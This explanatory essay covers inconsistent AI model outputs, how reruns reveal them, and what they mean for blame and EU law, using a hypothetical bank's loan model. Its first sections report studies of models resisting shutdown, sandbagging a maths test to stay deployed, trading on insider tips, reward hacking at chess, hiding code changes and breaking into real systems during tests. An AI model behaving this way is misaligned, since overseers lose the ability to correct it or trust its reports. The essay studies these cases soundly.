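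*Why did my model do that?*, a set of investigations into models' motives, asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The model found a file showing that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar, and it sometimes warned the investors. Changing the country to Sweden reduced the warnings only from 65% of runs to 59%. After the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, the same change reduced them from 19% to 3%. Investigators should also test some features in combination, because changing one may have little effect while other reasons for concern remain.

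### Three patterns of harm

Changing one feature of a request can show whether that feature mattered, but the investigator needs many variants to learn how the system generally treats a case. Suppose the model refused another applicant even though the bank's policy clearly requires approval. The investigator writes 20 variants of the request and runs each one 50 times. The table shows three hypothetical results.

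| Refusals out of 50 | Share of all runs | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 45 to 50 in every variant | About 95% | A settled tendency |
| 48 in one oddly worded variant, 0 or 1 in each of the others | About 5% | A fragile trigger |
| 0 to 6 in every variant | About 5% | A base rate |

A tendency that persists across reruns and rewordings is the easiest to find, because almost any test before launch would have revealed it. To fix it, the bank has to change the model or its instructions.

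The fragile trigger and the base rate produce the same average refusal rate, but they need different remedies. The bank can remove the trigger by changing one phrase, though untested wordings may contain others. If refusals are rare but spread across every wording, changing one phrase won't prevent them, so the bank would need a separate check on each decision, such as a second model or a person who reviews refusals.

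Real results are often mixed. The original loan example combines a strong effect of order with a lot of chance under each order.

### The insider-trading test, reworded

Researchers face the same problem when they test whether a model will break rules. In 2024, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn published a scenario in which a language model trades shares for a struggling company. The model receives a tip about an unannounced merger, along with a reminder that management disapproves of insider trading, and the researchers check whether it trades on the tip.

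A later replication gave seven models the original scenario and 36 rewritten versions, with 300 runs of each at temperature 0.7. The rewrites changed details such as names, punctuation, formatting and sentence structure. Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models always refused to trade on the tip. The other four often traded on it, at rates that depended heavily on the wording. Three of them traded in 0% of runs under one version and 70% to 88% under another.

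With only the company's name changed, Llama 3.3 70B traded illegally in 88.3% of runs for "Phoenix Asset Management" and 43.0% for "Meridian Partners". Chance would move each rate by only about 6 points either way. The rate also varied much less across six repeats of the unchanged scenario, with 300 runs each, than it did when the wording changed.

Some of the changes were more than incidental, however. One rewrite named the trading agent "Gekko", the name of the insider trader in the film *Wall Street*. Some versions also changed small details, such as the size of a loss. The company names are better evidence, because it is hard to see why they should matter.

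The four models traded illegally more often with the published wording than they did on average across the rewrites. The published text may contain a subtle cue, or the models may have learned from discussions of the scenario during training. Either way, a test that used only that wording would have overstated how often these models break the law. For the three models that refused every time, the 36 rewrites make the result more convincing, but only for this scenario.

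### Misconduct or misunderstanding?

A model that misreads its instructions may misbehave in most runs even if it has no tendency to pursue goals of its own. Researchers can test whether misreading is the cause by making the instructions clearer and running the model again.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* did this for a scenario in which models appeared to resist being shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems, but partway through it learned that asking for the next one would shut down its machine. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem anyway.

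| Instructions | Compliant runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow the shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same priority, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each model. Google DeepMind concludes that the models were trying to finish the maths, and that the original result is evidence of a risk of accidents more than of a drive for survival. The first figure also overstates the resistance, because it counts harmless actions such as saving work as non-compliance.

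A commenter on the article disagreed with this interpretation. They argued that a model might work out that avoiding shutdown helps it finish its task, yet still obey a clear order not to avoid it. The order would then suppress the behaviour without showing that ambiguity had caused it. Someone replied that such reasoning about the task would fully explain the results without a general drive to survive. The two sides largely agree about what the model did but disagree about whether it is a warning of worse behaviour to come. The reruns can't settle that disagreement, but they show that the original scenario is poor evidence of a wish to survive for its own sake.

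*Why did my model do that?* investigated models that deliberately did badly on a maths test. A document stated that if they scored above 50%, they would not be deployed and would lose their knowledge of arithmetic. DeepSeek R1 underperformed in 60.5% of runs. Its written reasoning suggested that it often thought the user wanted a low score. When the researchers made it clearer that the document was not an instruction, DeepSeek R1's rate fell to 4.2% and o3's from 31.6% to 0%.

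The choice of edit mattered a great deal. When the researchers added that the test was meant to measure the model's maximum ability, R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. It sometimes quoted the new sentence and then justified underperforming anyway. In another task, they replaced a serious evaluation with a casual game to see whether the stakes affected cheating. The casual version also made the model more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, so the edit changed both the stakes and how the model interpreted the task.

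A researcher involved in earlier tests of o3 disputed the conclusion about that model. He said it had underperformed under many prompts without the confusing sentence, and mainly when the threatened consequences concerned its own deployment or knowledge. He also argued that some combination of edits can make almost any misbehaviour disappear. One of the investigators replied that these edits targeted only the confusion, but accepted that the original claim about o3 was too strong. The explanation is better supported for R1, whose full reasoning is visible, than for o3.

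Better tests can rule out confusion from the start. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* recommends instructions with one clear meaning, no hints that push the model towards the bad act, and a realistic situation. *AM-Bench* (2026) instead grades each response on whether the model understood the scenario and its consequences, separately from how it justified its action. A harmful act is better evidence of a tendency when the model fully understood the situation than when it only partly did, although its written reasoning may not reveal what drove its choice.

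### One transcript and rare acts

A striking transcript records one run of one wording, and people usually share it because it is unusual. Readers can't tell from it whether the behaviour would occur in 90% of runs or in one run out of 10,000.

The explanation in a transcript can also be misleading. When the researchers asked Kimi K2.5 to justify its changes to the investors' email, its answers mentioned protecting investors in 100% of the runs where it warned them and ethical concerns in 84%. But removing the ethical problem reduced the warning rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change.

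In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity could replace reruns. Their automated system collects 30 responses to each prompt, looks for unexpected behaviour, and runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts to explain it. Other AI agents then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Agents with the tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until they are tested by experiment. Their experiments can miss modest effects, because with 30 responses per prompt, the margin of error on a difference can reach 25 percentage points.

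Outsiders can run such experiments on closed models too. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* describes tests of why GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheated at tic-tac-toe and chess. The researchers had only the access that paying customers have, and sampled the models repeatedly to measure how their actions affected what came next.

A single transcript proves that a system can behave in a particular way. Anthropic uses case studies of misbehaving agents for this purpose. Once researchers have an example, such as an agent hiding a change to code, they can measure how often similar behavior occurs and build safeguards against it.

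Rare acts can also do serious harm. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It attributed the break-ins to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet. Forkast reports that Anthropic found three incidents across six of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. The rate could be much higher among runs that had internet access.

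At a rate of one in 23,500 runs, a test of 100 runs would miss the behaviour 99.6% of the time, and a tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A bank that decided a million applications a year and made serious errors at the same rate would make about 43 serious errors a year.

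## Does variability lessen anyone's moral responsibility?

A bank can expect about 43 serious errors a year without knowing which applicants they will affect. If people are to blame only for what they control and can foresee, this unpredictability seems to excuse the bank.

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) treats control and knowledge as separate conditions for blame. People who did not know that their action could lead to harm still meet the knowledge condition if they should have known.

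### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a machine can learn, there may be nobody who meets these conditions. An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do. An operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results, and if the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour.

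Matthias gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the system had adjusted its own settings after installation. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold people responsible in such cases, and that society cannot simply give up these machines because simpler programs cannot do their work.

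A similar argument applies to the bank's model, although it does not learn from its decisions. Even someone who knew the exact probabilities could not have predicted whether the model would refuse this applicant.

The usual reply is that the bank could foresee roughly how many people would be harmed, even if it could not foresee which ones. Suppose its policy clearly requires approval for 10,000 applicants a year, and the model has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing each one. The expected number of wrongful refusals is then 100 a year. If the errors are independent, the actual number will fall between about 80 and 120 in 95% of years, and a year without any is practically impossible. The bank knows this and controls whether the system runs.

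Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote. He argues that knowing 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance doesn't help settle who is responsible, because it doesn't guarantee against errors. He is right that the statistic gives nobody control over a single run, but blame doesn't generally require knowing who will be hurt. Someone who drops bricks from a bridge onto a busy road is to blame even if they can't predict which car will be hit.

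Foreseeing harm does not by itself make someone blameworthy. Car makers know that some people will die in their cars, and doctors who run a vaccination programme know that a few patients will react badly. In a doctoral thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, Porter traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate a task to the system, even though they later lack control and knowledge. In Porter's view, they are blameworthy if the purpose of delegating did not justify the risk they imposed on others.

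Whether variability lessens the bank's responsibility depends on what the bank gains from the model, how many wrongful refusals its underwriters would have made instead, and how cheaply it could have reduced the risk. Beckers builds the last consideration into a formal definition of responsibility, whose main condition is that the agent believed another available action would have made the outcome less likely. Suppose the bank's policy required it to approve the original applicant, and the bank knew the model was far more likely to refuse her if her debts were listed first. If the bank still listed them first, it would clearly meet this condition.

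Variability therefore partly excuses the bank. Nobody there singled out this applicant or could have stopped this particular refusal. But people at the bank made an ordinary choice, with time to think, to use the system with this template and without a check.

### Three developers

How much a developer could foresee depends on what it knew about its model. Suppose three developers each sell a bank a model that wrongly refuses some applicants.

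The first measured the spread of outcomes before release. If it published the results and explained how to reduce the risk, the bank can make an informed choice and takes on much of the responsibility, as the reader of a good manual does. If it withheld them, it is to blame even on Matthias's account, since he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers.

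The second developer never measured the spread, and Goetze contrasts two views on whether such ignorance is an excuse. According to Michael Zimmerman, people are to blame for harm they caused in ignorance only if the ignorance came from an earlier act that they knew was wrong. According to George Sher, people can be responsible even if they were never aware of acting wrongly, provided that their ignorance came from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make them who they are. A developer that met its launch date by knowingly skipping a test it owed its customers is to blame on either view. If nobody there ever thought to test whether the order of the facts affected the decisions, Zimmerman would excuse them, but Sher might not.

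This excuse is getting harder to believe, because suppliers' own documentation now warns that the order of options can affect a model's answer, and at Jev's price the investigator's 200 reruns would have cost less than three cents. Zimmerman's view also gives a cautious manager a reason not to measure the spread, since measuring it exposes the developer to blame and ignorance protects it. That is a good reason to judge developers by what they should have known, at least where the test is cheap and well known.

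The third developer could not have found the problem, because its model fails about once in a million runs, after a phrase nobody had reason to test. In Beckers's example, a hotel guest who turns on a light and causes a short circuit is not responsible, because she could not have known that it would happen. The developer has a similar but partial excuse for this failure, since it knows that models have weaknesses its tests will miss, while the guest had no reason to expect a short circuit. The developer could have disclosed this, and the bank could have given refused applicants a quick way to appeal.

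Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that if nobody can make a high-risk AI agent open to effective oversight, the right response is to postpone using it. But postponement can also do harm. Another of Matthias's examples is a system that detects lung cancer in biopsies in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to check each result would defeat its purpose, and patients there may be better off with a somewhat unpredictable system than with none. A bank that already employs underwriters would find it harder to justify an unpredictable system this way, unless it could show that its underwriters make more mistakes than the system does.

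### Two banks, one refusal

Two banks use the same model and template, and have tested the system equally well. Each receives an application that its policy requires it to approve, and each application has a 5% chance of being wrongly refused. The model refuses the first bank's application and approves the second's. Is the first bank more to blame?

Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck, after two 1970s articles by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), moral luck occurs when we can correctly judge someone for something that depends significantly on factors beyond her control. In one of its examples, two otherwise conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked and both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in the way. Most people would blame that driver more, yet most also accept that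 we should judge others only for what they control.

Those who judge by the risk taken would blame the two banks equally. Zimmerman defends this view by separating the scope of responsibility from its degree. On his view, the first bank is responsible for more, because an applicant lost her loan, but is no more to blame than the second. Others judge by the outcome and hold that wronging someone is worse than merely risking it, even if luck made the difference.

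Judging by outcomes is appealing partly because outcomes are evidence of how careful someone was. Suppose half of all banks are careful and have a 5% risk of wrongly refusing an applicant, while the other half are careless and have a 20% risk. Someone who knows only that a bank wrongly refused an applicant should raise the probability that it is careless from 50% to 80%. But if the bank's system can be rerun, the risk can be measured directly. If 1,000 reruns show a wrongful refusal rate of about 5%, the original refusal adds almost no evidence about how careful the bank was. Being able to rerun a system therefore removes one of the main reasons for judging by the outcome.

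Experiments on ordinary moral judgment support the same conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes studies by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery in which people read stories that differed only in how badly things turned out. People who compared both versions tended to find the two agents equally blameworthy. People who read only one version blamed the agent more when the harm was greater, almost entirely because they assumed the agent had been more negligent. Someone who hears only about the first bank may make the same assumption.

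No published experiment seems to have tested whether people blame an inconsistent AI system, or the company using it, more than a consistent one that does the same harm. The survey that found strong dislike of random choice between models asked about fairness, not blame. A direct test could tell all participants about the same wrongful refusal by a bank's AI system, then vary whether the system refuses every time the case is rerun or only 5% of the time, and whether the bank knew. The result is hard to guess, because people might blame the bank more for missing a consistent error, which is easier to catch before launch, but they might also find an arbitrary refusal more insulting.

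Luck matters less for a large bank than for a small lender. Two banks that each decide 10,000 clear cases with a 1% error rate will each wrongly refuse about 100 people, so neither can claim to have been much unluckier than the other. A small lender that decides 20 such cases with the same error rate has an 82% chance of making no errors, so a clean record is little evidence that it was careful.

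### Blame, apology and compensation

The two views agree more about what the applicant should receive than about whom to blame.

| | Judging by the outcome | Judging by the risk taken |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | The first bank deserves more | Both deserve the same, and none if the risk was reasonable |
| Apology | The first bank owes one, partly as an admission of fault | The first bank may owe one without being at fault |
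| Compensation | The first bank pays for the loss it caused | The applicant still needs compensation, but the banks could share the cost |

Williams explains how someone could owe an apology without being to blame. He imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would expect the driver to want to make amends and to feel what Williams calls agent-regret, which differs from a bystander's sadness. Susan Wolf describes a related virtue, which she compares to generosity, of taking responsibility for the consequences of your actions even when you are not at fault. Critics object that, besides hoping the driver will blame himself, we judge people who cause greater harm to be more to blame, and Wolf's virtue doesn't explain that judgment.

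Goetze applies a similar idea to computing professionals. He accepts that they may not be blameworthy for what an autonomous system does, but argues that their special connection with the system obliges them to take responsibility for its harms.

Baum and colleagues turn this into a duty to answer that holds regardless of fault. In their example, a researcher lets an AI agent handle her email, and it forwards a confidential manuscript to the wrong person. She owes the affected colleague an answer even if her instructions were sensible. She might justify what happened by showing that it was right, or excuse it by admitting that it was wrong but denying that she is to blame. If she can do neither, blame becomes appropriate.

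The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to prevent at the time. Baum and colleagues reply that the researcher had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. This reply fits the bank well, because the bank could test its template long before the application arrived. However, their account covers one person overseeing an agent, and they say extending it to institutions needs further work.

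Unlike Williams's lorry driver, a bank can also undo much of the harm. It can reconsider the application and, if the policy requires approval, make the loan.

Suppose 100 banks each take a 5% risk of wrongly refusing one applicant, and a wrongful refusal costs the applicant $2,000. On average, five applicants lose a total of $10,000. If each bank pays for the losses it causes, five banks pay $2,000 each and the others pay nothing. If the banks share the cost through a fund, each pays $100. Either way, the applicants receive the same amount and the average cost per bank is the same. The fund only removes the effect of luck on what each bank pays, and it could charge more to a bank whose reruns show a higher risk.

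Judging by risk also gives the second bank as much reason as the first to correct the template. It wronged nobody, but it uses the system that failed at the first bank.

### Could the system itself be responsible?

Even when no person seems to have had enough control, Goetze argues against blaming the model, because current systems lack the intentions, desires and sensitivity to moral reasons that responsibility requires. He compares blaming a machine to scolding the ocean for bad weather. Blame also works partly by getting wrongdoers to acknowledge what they ignored and do better, and it cannot have that effect on these systems.

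Variability matters most on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's influential account of control. They hold that people control an action if it comes from a psychological mechanism that is their own and responds to moral reasons. The mechanism must let people recognise reasons in a stable and understandable pattern, although they need not act on those reasons every time.

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) use an adapted version of this account, in which the test is whether a system follows the reasons of the people it serves. They compare such a system to a thermometer, whose mercury should move when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. Likewise, the bank's model should respond to the applicant's finances but not to the order of the lines.

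Sensitivity to incidental inputs shows that a model follows the relevant reasons imperfectly, not that it ignores them. The bank could measure the imperfection by finding how much extra income would change the odds of approval as much as swapping the lines does. If the answer were $200 a year, the layout would cause only a small error, but if it were $20,000, the layout would often outweigh real differences between applicants.

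Trivial circumstances affect people too. In the comparison of people and models on reworded instructions, reversing the order of the labels shifted people's answers, and judges give prison sentences that differ by years for the same crime. If every such effect ruled out responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. Fischer and Ravizza's account can allow for these effects because it requires only a general pattern, which can include lapses.

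This reply rebuts the claim that inconsistency alone keeps a system from being morally responsible, but it does not show that any system is responsible. A fixed scoring formula always responds to income and debt in the same way, yet nobody would call it blameworthy. Responsibility also requires that the mechanism be the agent's own and that the reasons it responds to include moral ones. Porter and colleagues list philosophers' other reasons for denying that AI systems are responsible, which range from a lack of consciousness to a lack of understanding. None of these reasons depends on how consistent the systems are.

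Beckers offers a weaker notion of responsibility that could apply to AI. He counts any action that results from the correct operation of a system's program as under the system's control, so that a system could use the definition to avoid causing harm. But he treats responsibility in this sense as coming before blame. Even if the bank's model met his definition, that would not excuse the bank.

### What each party controlled

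Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose dividing responsibility among people so that nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The table applies this rule to the loan.

| Party | What they control | What they can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, documentation and new versions | Sensitivity that it could have found, reduced or disclosed |
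| Deployer | Which decisions the model makes, the testing and the appeals | Using the model where the risk was not justified |
| Author of the prompt | The wording, the criteria and the order of the facts | Effects of the template that they had the means to test |
| User who enters the application | The accuracy of the facts, and how often to submit them | False entries, or resubmitting until the model approves |
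| Reviewer | Whether to accept the model's answer | Errors that they had the time and information to catch |

The rule protects people with little power. If a junior programmer wrote the template years ago and had no access to the model, she could not have tested how the order of the facts affected its decisions. Responsibility then lies with whoever assigned the work and later connected the template to a model. An applicant refused because of spelling mistakes could have written more carefully, but she had no way of knowing that spelling mattered.

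A reviewer may be allowed to overrule the model but unable to do so in practice. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off on the system's recommendations. Porter and colleagues add that a duty should be achievable with the support a person has, and should not conflict with her other tasks. If a loan officer has 90 seconds per file and a target for how many files to close, her duty to catch the model's errors meets neither condition, so the bank is more responsible than she is for the errors she misses.

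Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed quantity, so that one party's share reduces what is left for the others. On their view, dividing control among many parties need not leave each with a negligible share. If the developer supplied a faulty model and the bank failed to test it, each can owe the applicant a full answer, though they may not be equally to blame. The applicant still needs to know whom to ask first, and the bank is the obvious choice because it made the decision and holds the records.

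### Do reviewers pass the variability on?

Whether a human reviewer protects applicants from arbitrary results is partly an empirical question. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a selective US university during the 2022 admissions cycle, using two models that predicted each applicant's chance of admission and converted it to a score from 1 to 10. The models used the same method and kinds of information, but one was trained on data from one past year and the other on data from two. They were about equally accurate, yet gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants.

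For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see, and the officers did not know which model it came from. Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, those whose higher score was shown were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps between the scores did not have consistently larger effects.

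The 95% interval for the effect runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. The officers admitted only about 4% of these applicants when they saw the lower score, so an effect at the top of the interval would raise an applicant's chance of admission by roughly a quarter. The study rules out a strong dependence on the score, but not an effect large enough to matter to some applicants.

The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it but ignored modest differences. Lee and colleagues cannot tell which explains the result. If the officers gave the score little weight, they are responsible for their decisions much as they were before the models arrived. If they relied on it more broadly, the developer and the university share responsibility for how it shaped the officers' judgment.

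Some of the other studies that Lee and colleagues review are less reassuring. Sele and Chugunova found that people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Stevenson and Doleac found that higher risk scores led judges in Virginia to give longer sentences, although the judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. By contrast, a randomised trial by Imai and others found that giving judges a risk assessment before trial had little overall effect on their decisions. De-Arteaga and others found that child-welfare workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

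Discretion can also introduce its own bias. Albright studied a Kentucky bail reform that gave judges a default recommendation based on a risk score. Judges were more likely to override the recommendation with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

The admissions officers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They were experienced, they read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide and never used it as a cut-off. Lee and colleagues suggest that these features may explain the result, but their study did not vary them. A loan officer who sees only the word "refuse" and a "confirm" button is in a very different position.

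A bank could run the same experiment by showing each underwriter the model's answer from one of two equally defensible templates, chosen at random, and comparing the final decisions. If the decisions differed depending on the template, the bank could no longer claim that human review removed the template's influence.

### "The system is random"

A bank that doesn't want to answer for refusing an applicant can say that AI is unpredictable. This excuse is convenient because randomness is often part of the true explanation. Goetze warns that while it remains unclear who is responsible, technologists can accept praise for their systems and deflect demands to repair the harm they cause.

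In the loan example, variability explains less than it seems to. The gap between the two layouts comes from a template that someone wrote, and identical requests get different answers partly because someone chose that sampling temperature and decided to act on a single run. "The system is random" therefore describes how the refusal happened but not why the bank let a random draw decide.

Randomness can also be grounds for complaint. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects the non-determinism of machine learning with legal ideas of arbitrariness and due process. On that approach, a bank that blames randomness for its decision about an applicant may be conceding that the decision was arbitrary.

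People can be scapegoats too. A company might blame the reviewer who clicked "confirm", or claim that her presence shows the decision was under human control. Baum and colleagues cite research on how having a person in the loop can make decisions seem legitimate even when that person did not really control them. They warn that written rules and regular inspections can also end up giving only the appearance of control.

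To offer an honest excuse, the bank would have to say how often its system refuses applicants like this one, when it measured that rate, what it did to reduce it, and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. If it cannot say these things because it never checked, its problem is neglect, which randomness does not excuse.

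## How does the law treat harm from an inconsistent system?

A court hearing the loan applicant's case would normally examine one refusal and ask whether the bank wronged her. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, argue that this misses part of the problem, because the same process could have produced other decisions. Legal writing on machine learning mostly discusses individual decisions and overall error rates, and they want lawyers to consider the whole distribution of possible outcomes too. For the applicant, that distribution is 62 refusals and 38 approvals.

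### Outcomes as distributions

Cooper and colleagues also describe a developer who runs the same training code several times on different parts of the data and gets several models, each of which gives an applicant a slightly different credit score. If two applicants' ranges of scores overlap, some models will give them clearly different scores and others will give them similar ones. Nobody can check which models are right, because there is no true credit score. Once the developer picks one model, a court that sees only that model can't tell how easily an applicant's score could have been different.

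The paper calls a process stochastic if probability theory can describe its varying outputs. Other non-determinism comes from the software and hardware that run the process. For example, PyTorch, a widely used programming library, selects how to carry out some calculations while the program is running to save time. Applying probability theory to this second kind of variation may lead to unsound conclusions.

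Differences between models trained in the same way can have legal consequences. Cooper and colleagues cite experiments by Qian and others, who repeatedly trained models with the same data, procedure and random seed. Measures of fairness differed by up to 12.6% between these models, and in some cases one model met a US legal threshold for fairness while another did not.

Both kinds of variation also affect a hosted model's decisions. Sampling at a known temperature is random with fixed odds, but the number of other users on the server and the date of the next unannounced update have no fixed odds. An investigator can still measure how often the model refuses, but a rate measured in March describes a decision made the previous December only if conditions were similar. A court should therefore ask when an expert ran the tests as well as how many were run.

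Cooper and colleagues contrast machine learning with law, where judges have to explain their decisions and contradictions are treated as faults to correct. They accept that judges sometimes disagree, but consider the law largely predictable. In the survey, US judges' sentences for the same crime differed by years, which suggests that law and machine learning differ less in predictability than they claim. Their point about explanation is stronger, because people can ask a judge for the reasons behind a sentence, while rerunning the bank's model only produces another answer.

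### What a court could do with the numbers

Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. If listing debts first was a breach of the bank's duty, the reruns help the applicant, because that order was necessary for at least 71% of such refusals. But if the fair comparison is the layout that led to refusal half the time, the share could be anywhere from 19% to 81%, so the reruns can't establish whether it is above 50%.

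Compensation is also difficult because a defendant often pays in full or pays nothing. Cooper and colleagues borrow the legal scholar Adam Kolber's distinction between smooth laws, in which small changes in the facts produce small changes in the result, and bumpy laws like this one, in which they can produce large changes. Under such a rule, if 100 applicants each lost $2,000 after a refusal and the court accepted a single figure for the chance that the layout made the difference, the defendant would owe either $200,000 or nothing.

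| Chance that the layout made the difference | Loss the layout caused, on average | Bank pays under an all-or-nothing rule | Bank pays in proportion to the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | $142,000 | $200,000 | $142,000 |
| 40% | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |

Under the proportional rule, the bank pays the right total, but each applicant recovers only part of her loss, and some of the money goes to people whose refusals had nothing to do with the layout. The all-or-nothing rule can leave a bank with no reason to fix a fault that causes 40% of its wrongful refusals.

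The distribution of decisions across templates is also evidence about the bank's conduct before the applicant applied. Cooper and colleagues would ask whether a training process is robust enough to justify using any of the models it might produce. A court could ask the same about templates. If several equally defensible templates lead to very different decisions, the bank needs a better reason for its choice than the accuracy of the template it picked.

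### The EU AI Act: consistent, but by what measure?

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires consistency, but that requirement does not yet apply to lenders. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for a listed set of uses, which include credit assessment and employment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

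Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from these duties unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank therefore has a reason to launch early. If its supplier later replaces the model but keeps its name, the bank and the regulator could disagree about whether the design has changed significantly.

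The European Commission's *Article 15*, the official text of the consistency requirement, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Read literally, this concerns the level of performance over time. A lending model that was 90% accurate every month might satisfy it even if it wrongly refused different people each time the bank reran the same files.

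A later paragraph of the same article fits the loan example better. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment. A regulator could treat the gap between 62 and 18 refusals as such an inconsistency. But the article sets no maximum flip rate. Suppliers must declare accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not expressly require them to declare how often decisions change when someone reorders the facts.

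The European Commission's *Recital 74* ties consistency to a system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. That standard can become stricter as methods improve. A lender could once have argued that nobody knew how to remove the effect of option order, but published methods now remove it for some models. The missing standards, or eventually a court, will have to settle whether one successful method in one family of models is already "generally acknowledged".

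When a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the amended Act requires the original supplier to disclose known limitations and failure modes and give the company targeted access for testing. The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A bank that ignored such a restriction would have to find the order effect itself, and would have trouble blaming the supplier for it.

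### Logs that may not last long enough

The Act's logging rules also take effect when the postponed duties do. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The records must help people to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article sets detailed minimum contents only for the logs of certain biometric systems, such as the time of each use and the input that produced a match. For lending, it doesn't specifically require a record of the full prompt, the model version, the settings or the results of look-ups, so a bank could log every refusal without keeping enough information to reconstruct any of them.

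Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 26*. Under a separate rule, reproduced by the compliance company Cyberday, financial institutions must keep logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. The loan applicant's records may therefore be kept longer than those of a patient who used a medical app. Under the EU's new product liability rules, an injured patient can have three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. The deployer could delete the logs before then and still meet the six-month minimum.

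### A ban that depends on reproducibility

The amended Act already addresses variable output directly in one ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban covers certain AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It covers a system not intended for this only if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the supplier lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

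The text does not specify how often an outcome must occur to count as reproducible. A system that produced banned material in 2% of attempts would refuse most single requests, yet someone who tried 100 times would have an 87% chance of getting it at least once. If only the typical response counted, the ban would be easy to escape. The regulation's introductory text suggests that probability matters, since safeguards can be adequate if they sufficiently reduce the likelihood of such output. It also exempts users who generate the material by accident. This makes the supplier responsible for a foreseeable risk and the user for a deliberate act, much as a rule based on control would.

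### When is an inconsistent product defective?

The AI Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), governs compensation for injury. It covers products that companies put on the EU market or into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their laws to comply. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

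Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use professionally. A refused loan by itself is none of these, so the directive does not help the loan applicant. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025, according to Law360, so the applicant must rely on other law, such as contract, data protection or national rules on fault.

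The patient who wrote that her chest felt "maybe a bit tight" is in a stronger position. Suppose a medical app wrongly told her to stay at home, and she suffered a heart attack that prompt treatment would have prevented. When her apologetic message is rerun 100 times, the app gives this advice 30 times, compared with 5 times out of 100 for a message that describes the same symptom plainly. She has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not that the developer was careless.

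A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The developer might argue that the app gives good advice overall and that no adviser is perfect. The patient could answer that people are entitled to expect advice based on their symptoms, not their manners. Her argument is strong for the 25-point difference between the messages. It is less clear for the 5 wrong answers in 100 that remain with plain wording, because whether a 5% risk is acceptable depends on the app's purpose, instructions and foreseeable use.

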